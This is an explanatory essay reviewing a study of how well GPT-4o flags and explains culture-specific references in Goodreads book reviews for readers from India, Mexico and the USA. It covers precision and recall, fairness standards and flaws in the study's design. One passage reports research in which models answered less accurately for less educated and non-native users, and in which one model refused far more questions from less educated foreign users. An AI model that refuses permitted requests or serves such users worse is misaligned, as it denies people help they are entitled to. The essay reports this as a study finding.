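# Does a language model's cultural understanding serve all readers equally? Precision and recall by country and reading genre

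## What does it mean for a model to serve readers of different cultures equally?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work as reading assistants that pick out the references a particular reader may not know and explain them. For example, a reader in Ohio may not know what a restaurant review is praising when it recommends the machboos and the luqaimat. A reading assistant would mark both words and explain that machboos is a spiced rice dish from the Gulf and that luqaimat are small sweet dumplings. A reader in Kuwait wouldn't need either explanation, but someone who grew up without American fast food may not know that "the golden arches" means McDonald's.

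In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) use both examples to introduce an experiment comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with readers from India, Mexico and the USA. They wanted to know whether a model can do this job at all, and whether it does it as well for one country's readers as for another's. The answer to the second question depends a good deal on what "as well" means.

### Culture-specific items

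Words like machboos are an old problem for translators, who call them culture-specific items, or CSIs. A CSI is a word, phrase or reference that people outside a culture may not understand because they lack its background. The term comes from a 1996 essay by the Spanish translation scholar Javier Franco Aixelá. Before him Peter Newmark, the author of a well-known translation textbook, had sorted what he called "cultural words" into five groups:

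- ecology, such as plants and landscapes
- material culture, such as food, clothes and houses
- social culture
- organisations, customs, activities, procedures and concepts
- gestures and habits

Veselica Majhut (2012) points out in *Cultural Specificity in the Translation of Popular Fiction from English into Croatian* that Newmark offers this list in place of an explicit definition. Saha and colleagues put the same five categories into their instructions to GPT-4o and added two more, one for idioms and slang and one for anything else.

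In *Itens Culturais-Específicos em Tradução*, the Portuguese translation of his essay, Franco Aixelá (2013) argues that no fixed list of culture-specific words holds for all readers, because an item becomes culture-specific only when it reaches readers whose culture lacks the thing or gives it a different standing. The biblical lamb is easy to translate from Hebrew into Spanish or English, because all three traditions treat the animal as innocent and fit for sacrifice, but it becomes a problem in an Inuit language. April in the first line of *The Waste Land* is culture-specific for a German translator, because German poetry associates spring with May instead, but a mention of a character's April birthday is not. An item's status also changes over time. Franco Aixelá found that a 1933 translation of *The Maltese Falcon* italicized "golf" as an exotic word, while the 1967 and 1992 versions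 did not.

Jan Pedersen, another translation scholar, instead defines a cultural reference as one that an audience can identify if the thing it refers to is within their general knowledge. This definition suits a reading assistant better. McDonald's has restaurants in India and Mexico, so it exists in both cultures, but some readers don't know that the nickname refers to it.

### Precision and recall

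To score an assistant, testers need a record of what readers find hard. Suppose readers from one country read a review and together mark 8 spans, where a span is any stretch of text from a single word to several sentences. Those 8 spans are the human reference. The model then flags 10 spans for the same kind of reader, and 5 of them match spans the readers marked.

- Precision is the share of the model's flags that the human reference also contains: 5/10 = 0.50.
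- Recall is the share of the human reference that the model flags: 5/8 = 0.63.

The remaining 5 flags are needless because they explain things that nobody in the group marked. The 3 spans that readers marked but the model did not flag are misses.

Either precision or recall is easy to raise alone. If the review contains 40 phrases that might need a note, a model that flags all 40 has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. A model that flags only the phrase it rates as hardest, and gets it right, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.13. So a claim that a model is equally good for two groups has to hold for both numbers or specify one. Neither number measures the quality of the explanation that follows the flag.

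### Knowledge, values and what needs explaining

Researchers use "cultural alignment" to mean several abilities, including knowing facts about a culture, such as what goes into machboos, and expressing its values. To test whether a model can express a culture's values, they typically give it a question from the World Values Survey, such as whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled, and have it answer for people in a named country. They then compare its answer with what people there told the survey. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews 90 papers on culture and language models. Of the 55 that dealt with particular areas of meaning, such as food or social relations, 25 dealt with emotions and values.

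A reading assistant instead needs to identify what a reader from a given culture needs explained. That requires information about the culture's common ground, the knowledge and assumptions its members share. Adilazuarda and colleagues list common ground separately from values.

Dickins (2012), in *The translation of culturally specific items*, notes that the word "sharia" appears in the *Collins English Dictionary* but that many non-Muslims in Britain probably do not know it. A model may define the word correctly every time, but to decide whether to interrupt a British reader with the definition, it also needs to estimate roughly how many British readers already know the word. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, cite psychological research by Leung and colleagues that makes the same distinction between primary knowledge of a culture and an accurate estimate of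 what share of its people know or prefer something.

Models may find the estimate harder because the internet has plenty of text on what machboos is but probably far less on who failed to understand the word, since puzzled readers rarely write that down. A model can therefore know a great deal about India and still explain to Indian readers things they have known since childhood, or fail to explain an American name that few of them recognise. Models still need factual knowledge, since one that has never encountered the nickname "golden arches" can hardly explain it.

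Saha and colleagues warn that a model's bias towards the USA and the English-speaking world, a common concern, does not show that it performs well for readers there and badly for readers elsewhere. In theory, the opposite could be true, because readers need help with what is foreign to them. A model that knows American culture best might explain Hemingway well to a reader in Pune but struggle to explain Indian student slang to a reader in Ohio.

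Saha and colleagues' position paper on meta-cultural competence considers cultures that no test has covered. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns, from patterns alone, how two pairs of friends chat, well enough to impersonate a friend in either pair. When a third pair arrives with its own shared past, those patterns are useless, and the octopus should notice this and go back to listening. A model that scores well on a test about ten countries is like the octopus that knows only the first two pairs. The analogy is fair but imperfect, because the octopus has to keep up a deception, while a real assistant can ask its reader a question.

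### Three meanings of equal service

Saha and colleagues define equitability as a model's ability to "maintain the parity between its performance and the user's need across cultures". They give no formula, and the word "need" affects what counts as parity. The example below compares three invented assistants on a set of reviews in which readers in group A mark 80 spans and readers in group B mark 20.

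| Assistant | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Misses, group A | Misses, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 |
| Y | 0.88 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.90 | 24 | 2 |

Assistant X scores equally for both groups but leaves group A with four times as many unexplained references as group B, because group A had four times as many references to begin with. Assistant Y scores higher for group A, where the need is greater, and leaves both groups with the same number of unexplained references, which is one natural reading of parity between performance and need. Assistant Z is unequal in both scores and unexplained references, but only Z reaches a recall of 0.60 for both groups. Group B is best off with Z. Group A would prefer Y, but would choose Z over X.

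These standards have close relatives in the general literature on fairness. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from an open-source project that builds tools for measuring fairness, sets out several:

- Demographic parity would require the assistant to flag the same share of phrases for every group. For reading help this is a poor goal, since a Kuwaiti and an Ohioan do not need the same notes.
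- Equal opportunity requires equal recall.
- Equalized odds requires equal recall and also that the assistant flag, for every group, the same share of the phrases that the group understands perfectly well.
- Bounded group loss sets a minimum standard. It requires that the average error for each group *a* stay under a fixed limit: E[loss | group = *a*] ≤ ζ for every *a*. The groups may differ as much as they like below the limit.

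Fairlearn recommends bounded group loss mainly for problems of service quality, and warns that some fairness measures cannot be satisfied at the same time. This conflict comes from different ideas of what is fair, so it cannot be resolved mathematically.

In practice, Saha and colleagues judged equitability by whether precision and recall were similar across groups, which is the equal-scores standard, and treated the low overall level as a separate matter. This standard is reasonable to measure, but it is weaker than their definition because assistant X would meet it without meeting the definition.

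### Uneven service as a harm

Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. It can occur even when everyone has the same access to the same tool. Fairlearn distinguishes it from an allocation harm, where a system withholds something like a job or a loan. The idea is also used outside research papers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* includes quality of service across demographic groups among its fairness goals.

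*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, divides the harm of unequal service into alienation, increased labour, and loss of the service or its benefit. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) applies the same division to generative AI. Much of the evidence in the older review concerns speech recognition, where one study found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and where people reported changing the way they talk so that the system would recognise their speech. With a reading assistant, the extra labour is looking up whatever the model missed. Alienation might come from needless flags, if a reader in Delhi keeps getting explanations of Indian food. A reader who tires of either will switch the tool off and lose its benefit. The stakes are small for a single book review, but they grow if the same assistant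 goes through a contract or a medical leaflet.

A language model can serve people differently depending on how they are described. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) showed this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* with three models of that time, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus. They placed a short user biography before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country. All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately for less educated users and for non-native English speakers. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did significantly worse for people from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared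 with 3.61% without a biography. The researchers concede that their invented biographies leaned towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect, and the study included no real users.

### Country and genre as stand-ins for culture

Comparing cultures requires a way to sort people into them. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers, and none explicitly defined culture. Researchers instead use measurable proxies for it. Demographic proxies describe people by region, language, religion, age or class. Semantic proxies describe an area of life or meaning, such as food, kinship or etiquette. A study of festivals in Indonesia uses one of each. Region is the most common demographic proxy, used in 37 of the 90 papers, followed by language in 35.

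Country is a convenient proxy for culture because recruiters can ask for it and a model can take it as an instruction. It is also better than nothing when an assistant knows nothing else about a new user. But it hides a lot of variation within countries. Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, collected 8,817 culture-specific items from 36 Indian states and territories, yet still grouped communities such as the Bodo and the Rabha under the state of Assam. Caste rarely appears in this research, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute to the field's reliance on Western debates about diversity. Cultural items can also belong to more than one country. Dickins wonders whether curry is still an Indian dish or now also a British one, given how many people in Britain eat it. In the experiment with book reviews, some readers marked cultural references as difficult even in reviews of books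 from their own country, which Saha and colleagues attribute to how much culture varies within a country.

The study's other proxy is a preference for fiction or non-fiction, which it classes as semantic. That label fits loosely, because a taste in books is a fact about the reader, like age, rather than an area of meaning, like food or kinship. Still, the preference probably captures something that country misses, because what people read affects which names and ideas they have come across. But two categories are very few. One review in the study mentions "a classic Heinlein female", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. A science fiction fan in Mexico City may get the reference and a devoted romance reader in Chicago may not, though both would count as fiction readers and only the American shares a country with Heinlein.

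## How did the study find out what each group of readers does not understand?

Saha and colleagues showed people short book reviews in English and asked them to highlight whatever they found difficult. GPT-4o then sorted the highlighted spans into cultural and non-cultural ones, and the cultural spans became the human reference for scoring GPT-4o as a reading assistant. The most serious objection to the study's design is that GPT-4o helped produce the reference it was scored against.

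### The book reviews

The reviews come from Goodreads, a website where readers rate and discuss books. MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where three of the four researchers work, explains that they chose Goodreads because books are cultural artefacts, reviewers often make cultural references, and the reviews follow a fairly standard form. McAuley Lab, a research group in San Diego, had already collected the reviews, and its *Goodreads Datasets* download page lists more than 15 million review records.

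Saha and colleagues reduced this to 57 reviews in five steps:

1. They asked GPT-4o for the top 20 famous authors of fiction and non-fiction from each of Ethiopia, India and the USA.
2. They kept books by these authors that had at least 50 reviews, and only reviews of 50 to 200 words.
3. They drew about 3,100 of these reviews at random, with at least 250 for each country.
4. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list the CSIs in each review for fiction and non-fiction readers from India, Mexico and the USA, and rate how familiar each item would be.
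5. They drew 57 at random from the reviews in which GPT-3.5 had found at least one unfamiliar item.

The final sample has 25 reviews of American books, 18 of Indian books and 14 of Ethiopian books, split almost evenly between fiction and non-fiction. GPT-3.5 filtered the reviews to ensure enough cultural material, so the sample doesn't measure how difficult Goodreads reviews are in general. The filter may not have distorted the sample much, though, because GPT-3.5 found CSIs in almost every review it read, and the average was about six per review both before and after the final draw.

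The study included Mexican readers but no Mexican books, and no Ethiopians read the reviews of Ethiopian books. Only the Indian and American participants can therefore show whether people find reviews of their own country's books easier to understand.

The country label also belongs to the book, so a review of an Ethiopian book may not mention anything Ethiopian. A screenshot of the marking task shows a review of Abraham Verghese's *Cutting for Stone*. Verghese grew up in Ethiopia with Indian parents and made his career in the USA. The reviewer complains about absurd plot turns, flat female characters and long descriptions of medical procedures, none of which requires knowledge of Ethiopia to understand.

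### Why the researchers stopped asking about culture

The team ran three pilots before the main study. In the first, six researchers from India, Ethiopia and the USA read a review and marked the CSIs they did not understand because of their cultural background. Together they marked 13, including "gateway book" and "Harlequins", a brand of romance novel.

The participants found the question awkward. They had to guess which culture the review came from before they could decide what was foreign about it, and they had to speak for their own culture as a whole. They also couldn't easily separate cultural difficulty from other kinds. An Indian reader who doesn't recognise "Harlequins" may not know the name because they grew up in India, or because they have never read romances. The participants also disagreed about how to categorise items. Three people classified "Harlequins" as material culture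 and one as language.

For the second pilot, the team no longer mentioned culture in the question and asked three colleagues to mark anything they found hard or unfamiliar in five reviews each. This felt more natural, but people also marked spelling mistakes and difficult vocabulary. The length of the text they marked varied widely. In a passage about desert housing and air conditioning, one person marked "green air conditioning" while another marked two stretches that together covered the entire passage.

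In the third pilot, the team put the new question to 13 paid participants from India and the USA, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They all read the same review in Google Forms. Some marked nothing, some marked the whole text, and a few marked the author's name and the book's title. The team then switched to Label Studio, a program designed for highlighting text.

Dropping culture from the question was sensible, because people generally know what they don't understand but often not why. But it meant that someone had to decide afterwards which of the readers' marks were cultural. It also gave the readers and the model different tasks. The researchers told GPT-4o, as a reading assistant, to find items that the reader might find hard "due to my cultural background", which is very close to the question they had abandoned for humans.

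### The readers and the marking task

Fifty people completed the main study: 8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the USA. They first answered questions about where they had spent most of their time before turning 18, their education and age, how many books they read a year and which genres they preferred.

Each review came with eight questions. For the central one, readers highlighted every span that an explanation would help them understand and rated it as completely, very or somewhat unfamiliar. "Somewhat unfamiliar" meant something they had come across occasionally and basically understood, so a highlight doesn't always mean that the reader didn't understand the span. Saha and colleagues do not separate the three levels in their results. The other questions included whether the reader had read the book, how well they had understood the review's main idea, and whether they thought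 their background had affected their understanding.

Readers worked in batches of 12 reviews and received £7.50 to £8 per batch. The median batch took 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly three minutes per review. Indian readers evaluated about 25 reviews each, compared with 10 or 11 for the Mexicans and Americans. The eight Indian readers therefore supplied nearly a third of all the evaluations, and the data on what Indian readers find hard comes from only those eight people.

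The team collected 761 responses and kept 668 after removing those that contradicted themselves. They dropped a response if the reader reported not understanding something but marked no spans, or reported understanding everything but marked spans anyway. This filter would miss a participant in a hurry who marked nothing and said that everything was clear, since that response is consistent and earns the same payment. Some of the reviews that appear to have caused no difficulty may have been answered this way.

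### How GPT-4o sorted the marks

The readers had marked whatever they found hard, from American authors to the word "abridged", but the researchers needed only the cultural spans. According to the paper, GPT-4o decided which spans were cultural, although MBZUAI's article says the readers did.

Saha and colleagues first used ChatGPT to build a set of categories. They gave it a few reviews with the readers' marks and had it propose a scheme, then revise it using the marks of 20 more participants. Two linguistic experts reviewed the result. The final scheme has five classes. Four combine cultural or non-cultural with linguistic or non-linguistic, and the fifth is for poor annotations, such as a highlight over most of the review.

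GPT-4o then received each review and all the spans that readers from any country had marked in it. It classified each span, gave a short reason, and grouped the spans that referred to the same thing, so that "Muir woods" and "John Muir?" became one item. This grouping left 245 distinct items, 116 of them cultural.

GPT-4o saw the marks from all three countries together, so it classed items as cultural in general rather than for a particular reader. This fits poorly with Franco Aixelá's point that whether an item is culture-specific depends on the reader. For example, an Indian who doesn't understand a phrase from Indian student slang has a different problem from an American who doesn't understand it.

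Overlapping highlights are difficult to group. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2025), a follow-up that uses the same data, gives the example of a phrase about "the Beats in On The Road" and "Ken Kesey's Merry Pranksters", two American countercultural movements. A reader who knows neither may highlight the whole phrase, while someone else highlights only part of it. No grouping handles this neatly, because the longer highlight contains two references and the shorter one may contain only one.

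Two graduate students from linguistics and computer science each judged whether 120 randomly chosen GPT-4o annotations were correct. Of the 54 annotations they both judged, they agreed on whether the class was correct for 48 (89%) and whether the grouping was correct for 52 (96%).

These two percentages measure how often the students agreed with each other, whether they thought GPT-4o was right or wrong. The model's accuracy can be worked out by also counting the cases where at least one student accepted its answer. For the class, this happened in 51 of the 54 shared cases (94%). The students disagreed about 6 cases, so both accepted the class in 45 (83%) and both rejected it in 3. For the grouping, at least one student accepted GPT-4o's answer in every case, and both accepted it in 52.

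Saha and colleagues estimate an error of about 10% for the classes and 15% for the grouping, but later in the paper they give the 15% for the cultural classification instead. The later version fits the counts better, because the students found very few errors in the grouping in the shared cases. An error of 10% to 15% would put about 25 to 37 of the 245 items in the wrong class. Some of these errors would not affect the human reference, which stays the same whether or not a cultural item counts as linguistic.

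### What the readers found difficult

An evaluation is one person's reading of one review. Readers marked nothing as difficult in 51% of evaluations, at least one cultural span in 33%, and only non-cultural spans in the remaining 16%.

The figure in the paper's abstract is much higher, at 83% of reviews with at least one culturally difficult item. Both numbers are right, but about ten people read each review, and a review counted towards the 83% if it puzzled just one of them. The 33% is a better guide to how often a given person would want cultural help with a given review, though it applies to reviews that the researchers had selected for containing something unfamiliar.

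The paper's counts don't quite match. The abstract and methods describe 57 reviews, but the 83% is 50 out of 60. The filtering left 668 responses, but the results cover 611 evaluations. This is probably partly because the study once included books from the United Arab Emirates. An appendix table has a row for "Ethiopia & UAE", and the possible answers to where participants grew up include the UAE but not Mexico. Pandey and colleagues also list the books' countries as India, Ethiopia and the USA in the main text, but as India, the UAE and the USA in the appendix.

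The averages in the appendix table work out to about 636 evaluations. If that table covers 60 reviews and the main results cover 57, three Emirati reviews with 25 evaluations between them would account for the difference, but 32 of the 668 responses would still be unexplained. The main percentages don't change, because the table's averages also give 51% of evaluations with no difficulty and 33% with a cultural difficulty.

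To compare countries, the last column here divides the same table's averages for culturally difficult reviews by its averages for reviews read.

| Readers from | Books from | Evaluations with any difficult span | Evaluations with a cultural span |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Ethiopia and UAE | 41% | 23% |
| India | India | 57% | 34% |
| India | USA | 70% | 48% |
| Mexico | Ethiopia and UAE | 22% | 12% |
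| Mexico | India | 57% | 38% |
| Mexico | USA | 55% | 39% |
| USA | Ethiopia and UAE | 32% | 22% |
| USA | India | 55% | 41% |
| USA | USA | 43% | 33% |

Indian readers had more cultural difficulty with American books than with Indian ones (48% against 34%), and American readers had more with Indian books than with American ones (41% against 33%). Mexican readers, for whom all the books were foreign, found the Indian and American ones equally hard. This pattern fits what one would expect if culture makes a difference, but the samples are small. The Indian readers' figures, for example, come from 40 of 83 evaluations for American books and 21 of 62 for Indian ones. Neither the Indian nor the American gap would be statistically significant on a standard test. That test also assumes that the evaluations are independent, which is doubtful because eight people made all the Indian ones.

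The Ethiopian and Emirati books don't fit the pattern. They were foreign to readers in all three countries, yet caused them the least trouble. The reviewers of these books may have written mostly about plot and style, like the reviewer of *Cutting for Stone*. If so, a book's origin doesn't reliably predict how much cultural knowledge readers need to understand a review of it.

In the reviews that readers found hard, the difficulty was cultural somewhat more often for Americans (73%) than for Mexicans (67%) or Indians (64%). This may be because fewer of the Americans had trouble with the English itself. Mexican readers often marked "abridged", and Indian readers often marked "cockatiel".

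Cultural differences would explain some of the most frequently marked spans. Indian readers marked Al Gore's new movie and Hemingway's Lost Generation. American and Mexican readers marked "topper from engineering institute", an Indian expression for the student with the best results, and Americans marked the Bollywood film *3 Idiots*. Cultural differences explain less well why Americans also marked Muir Woods, a forest near San Francisco, and a collection of essays by Ralph Waldo Emerson. With a few exceptions, readers from all three countries had trouble with the 15 most frequently marked spans. This list suggests considerable overlap, although Saha and colleagues conclude that CSIs are distinct across cultures.

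### How far readers from the same country agreed

A human reference for "Mexican readers" makes most sense if Mexican readers tend to find the same things hard. To test this, Saha and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement the researchers observed and D_e is the disagreement they would expect if people marked spans at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. An alpha of 0.14 means that readers disagreed 14% less than they would by chance.

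| Readers from | Alpha, all difficult spans | Alpha, cultural spans |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Mexico | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| USA | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Across all difficult spans, people from the same country agreed hardly more than they would by chance. They agreed more on cultural spans, which Saha and colleagues take as evidence of "a level of consensus" within each country. They suggest that an assistant could use such items as a starting point for a new user it knows nothing else about. In their discussion, they go further, calling CSIs an agreed set of items that people within a culture do not understand. An alpha of 0.11 to 0.14 is too low to support that claim, since researchers who use the measure to check data quality usually want at least 0.67.

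Agreement was higher on the easier question of which reviews contained something culturally difficult, at 0.34 among Mexicans and 0.26 among Indians. Indian readers agreed less with Americans (0.20) and Mexicans (0.12) than with one another. But American readers agreed more with Indians and Mexicans than with one another, so even the review-level results show little sign of a shared national pattern for the USA.

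Agreement can be low even when the readers do the task well, because two people from Guadalajara can know different things and both report it accurately. Saha and colleagues note that errors in GPT-4o's sorting would also lower alpha. Pandey and colleagues found that the readers agreed significantly more with each other than with the spans that four language models picked out for them, which is some evidence that the marks contain a real signal.

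Other research finds a similar spread within a single country. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of everyday cultural knowledge in India, asked people in five regions the same questions and found that all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of them. The questions were about what people do, not what they fail to understand, so this figure isn't directly comparable with alpha. Still, it would be surprising if eight Indians who differ in region, education and taste had the same gaps in their knowledge.

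### Is the test circular?

The study used OpenAI's models at almost every stage before testing one of them, GPT-4o. GPT-4o proposed the authors, GPT-3.5 helped to select the reviews, ChatGPT drafted the categories and GPT-4o sorted the marks.

This could make GPT-4o's recall look better than it is in two ways. First, a review could not enter the study if GPT-3.5 overlooked every unfamiliar reference in it, and GPT-4o may well overlook the same references, since the same company trained both models. Second, if GPT-4o didn't recognise a marked span as cultural when sorting, the span dropped out of the human reference, so failing to flag it as an assistant didn't lower GPT-4o's recall.

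The objection is limited because the readers marked their spans without seeing any suggestions from a model, so GPT-4o could remove items from the human reference but not add them. The two graduate students who checked its decisions also accepted most of them, which is reassuring about gross errors. But they judged GPT-4o's answers instead of sorting the spans themselves, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful label. They did not check the choice of reviews. Saha and colleagues also report a single error rate for all countries, which doesn't show whether the sorting was worse for one group's marks than for another's.

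The examples in the paper suggest that the filtering may have affected the countries unequally. GPT-4o classed "topper from engineering institute" as non-cultural, although Saha and colleagues describe it as a colloquial Indian expression. The phrase was among the most common difficulties for Mexican and American readers but not for Indian ones. Leaving it out therefore changed the human reference for Mexico and the United States and probably made little difference for India.

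The labels are also inconsistent. A mention of the Indian novel *The Oath of the Vayuputras* is labelled non-cultural in a list of the most common difficulties overall, but cultural in the lists by country. "Ofost", evidently a typing error in a review, is labelled cultural in the overall list and non-cultural in the lists by country. "Curmudgeon" is labelled cultural and "abridged" non-cultural, though both are ordinary English words that a reader could look up.

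As a reading assistant, GPT-4o flagged "topper" and "engineering institute" as cultural, although its own sorting had classed them as non-cultural. This lowered its precision, because the researchers scored it only against the cultural items. Saha and colleagues count 26 cases in which the assistant flagged something that readers had marked as difficult but that the sorting had classed as non-cultural. So the circular design can also work against GPT-4o, by penalising it for explaining things that readers wanted explained. The results show these penalties but not any references that GPT-4o missed in both roles, so it's hard to say which effect is larger.

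Two fixes would take fairly little work. People from each of the three countries could sort the 245 items again without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Saha and colleagues have released their data, so this should be possible. Or the researchers could skip the sorting and score the model against everything that readers marked, since a reader who is stuck on "abridged" wants help with it whether or not the word is cultural. The model would then need different instructions, because it was asked to find only cultural items.

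## How well did GPT-4o do for each country and genre?

GPT-4o found about 65% of the cultural references that readers had marked as difficult, and about half of its flags matched one of those references. Saha and colleagues report similar results for India, Mexico and the USA, but worse ones for Americans who prefer non-fiction. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what instructions GPT-4o received and what counted as a match.

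### The cultural mediator prompt

Saha and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was "a cultural mediator who understands all cultures across the world". They wrote the rest of the prompt in the voice of a reader, who describes their background (for example, a well-educated fiction lover who grew up in urban Mexico), names the book, its author and its genre, and then gives the review. The researchers varied the reader's country and favourite genre to create six profiles for each of the 57 reviews.

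GPT-4o then had to do seven things in one response:

1. List the CSIs that the reader might find hard to understand.
2. Put each one into a category, such as ecology or customs.
3. Rate it as familiar, somewhat familiar, unfamiliar or ambiguous for people from the reader's culture. "Ambiguous" meant that most people know the item but interpret it in different ways.
4. Rate how much it gets in the way of understanding the review.
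5. Give a reason for choosing it, in at most 50 words.
6. Explain it in at most 20 words.
7. Rewrite the whole review so that the reader can follow it.

GPT-4o could also answer that the reader would find nothing difficult. The researchers set the temperature to 0 so that the model would choose its most likely wording each time and give nearly the same answer in repeated runs.

Saha and colleagues scored only the list of CSIs, not the categories, explanations or rewritten reviews, although they present the study as an evaluation of how well GPT-4o identifies, categorises and explains cultural items.

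GPT-4o could list an item as hard for the reader and then rate it as familiar, meaning that most people from the reader's culture know it. This probably happened, because GPT-3.5 had listed items at various levels of familiarity when the researchers used it to select the reviews. Saha and colleagues do not explain whether they dropped the familiar items before scoring, which could affect precision. If GPT-4o lists ten items and five match the human reference, its precision is 0.50. If it rated three of the other five as familiar, dropping those three would raise precision to 5/7, or 0.71, without changing recall. A real assistant could easily hide familiar items from the reader.

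All six profiles also describe a well-educated city dweller. Human readers could choose "rural" and "no formal qualifications" on their questionnaire, so GPT-4o may sometimes have been advising a different sort of person from the one who marked the review.

### When a flag counts as a match

Because GPT-4o and the readers rarely picked out exactly the same words, Saha and colleagues compared spans by meaning. They used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is:

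cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The study counted a flag as matching a cluster of human spans if the similarity was at least 0.5.

Pandey and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the original study, later criticised this rule. In their example, a reader highlights a passage that mentions the naturalist John Muir, Muir Woods, Muir's book *Stickeen*, and *The Moral Equivalent of War* by the philosopher William James. One model flags Muir and Muir Woods, and another flags only Muir. Both score a perfect 1.0 under the rule, although neither would help a reader who has never heard of William James. When Pandey and colleagues split the passage into its five references and required exact matches, the scores fell to 0.4 and 0.2.

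The rule overstates recall in that example. It could also overstate precision, since a flag on "Hemingway" would probably match "Hemingway's Lost Generation", which Indian readers often marked, even though some of them may have needed help only with the Lost Generation. The rule can also be too strict. One reader highlighted a whole phrase about the easiest thing the reviewer had read by "DFW" (the novelist David Foster Wallace). If GPT-4o flagged only the initials, the similarity might fall below 0.5, and the reference would count as both a needless flag and a miss.

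To fix this, Pandey and colleagues had three experts split and correct all the spans by hand. This cut the average length of the readers' spans from 6.3 words to 3.3, and of four models' spans from 5.2 to 3.4. They used the cleaned data for other tests but reported no new precision or recall for GPT-4o, so it's unclear which way its scores would move. The cleaning could also change the comparison between countries. For instance, if Mexican readers tend to highlight longer passages than Americans, a length-sensitive rule will affect the two groups differently.

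### The pooled overlap

Saha and colleagues first combined GPT-4o's flags for all six profiles and compared them with everything readers from any country had marked. The readers had marked 245 distinct items, 116 of which GPT-4o had earlier classified as cultural.

- 96 of the items GPT-4o flagged matched something that readers found difficult (83%).
- 70 matched something difficult and cultural (60%).
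- 26 matched something difficult that was not classed as cultural (22%).

The percentages are confusing because all three counts are divided by 116, the number of cultural items in the human reference. 70/116 makes sense as recall, but 96 and 26 include items outside the reference, so it makes little sense to express them as a share of it.

There is another possibility. Saha and colleagues describe the 26 as 22% of the items that GPT-4o identified, which would be correct if GPT-4o also happened to flag exactly 116 distinct items. The two readings lead to different conclusions about precision:

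| Pooled result | If GPT-4o flagged 116 items | If its total is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that match any difficult item | 83% | unknown |
| Flags that match a cultural item | 60% | unknown |
| Cultural items that GPT-4o found | 60% | 60% |
| All difficult items that GPT-4o found | 39% | 39% |

The coincidence is possible but a little suspicious. When Pandey and colleagues ran GPT-4o and three other models on the same reviews with almost the same prompt, the models produced 600 distinct combinations of review and span after cleaning, an average of at least 150 per model. The average may not hold for GPT-4o, and the two teams counted spans differently, so this is only a hint that GPT-4o's total was higher than 116. The total matters to a reader because a higher one would mean that more flags matched nothing anyone had marked, for example 54 of 150 (36%) instead of 20 of 116 (17%).

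The 26 matches with non-cultural items include "tennis lingo", "western diseases", "courtroom dramas", "bogged down" and "Iraq-centric". Saha and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because GPT-4o made errors when it sorted the readers' marks, which is plausible. Their other explanation is that 50 readers cannot mark everything that people from their cultures would find difficult. This explains the flags that matched nothing, but not these 26 items, which readers did mark.

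"Topper" and "engineering institute" also appear as separate flags in this list, although readers usually marked them as a single phrase. Saha and colleagues do not say whether such a pair counts as one match or two.

### Precision and recall by group

For the main comparison, Saha and colleagues scored GPT-4o against the cultural items only, for each country, genre preference and combination of the two. Precision was about 0.49 and recall about 0.65. They describe recall as comparable across the three countries but do not say the same about precision. Recall was also higher than precision for both genres and for the combinations of country and genre.

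The exception was non-fiction readers from the USA, for whom GPT-4o's performance dropped. The text does not specify the size of the drop or whether precision, recall or both fell.

Saha and colleagues take the higher recall as a sign that GPT-4o can capture a variety of CSIs and is aware of variation between readers. A simpler explanation is that it flags a lot. If each flag matches at most one human item, the number of matches equals precision times the number of flags, and also recall times the number of human items. Therefore:

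flags / human items = recall / precision = 0.65 / 0.49 ≈ 1.33

GPT-4o flagged about a third more items than the readers marked. Any model that flags more items than the readers did will have higher recall than precision, whether or not it understands how readers differ.

The paper calls 0.49 and 0.65 the "overall" scores, but the pooled recall was 70/116, or 0.60. Both recall figures can be right if 0.65 is an average over groups. An item that readers in all three countries marked counts once in the pool but three times across the country scores. The average can therefore be higher than the pooled figure if GPT-4o is better at finding references that puzzle readers in every country than those that puzzle readers in only one. That would be a weakness in a cultural assistant, which should distinguish what is obscure in one place from what is obvious in another. The gap is small and the published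 scores are approximate, so the item-by-item data may not show this pattern.

### What the scores mean for a reader

For every 100 cultural items that readers mark in a set of reviews, GPT-4o produces about 133 flags. About 65 of these match the readers' marks, and the other 68, or 51% of the flags, are needless. GPT-4o leaves about 35 of the marked items unexplained.

Pandey and colleagues tested four models and give an example of each kind of mistake. All four flagged "FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, even for readers whose other marks suggested they knew American culture. The models also sometimes failed to flag "home run", a baseball term, for readers whose marks suggested they were unfamiliar with American culture.

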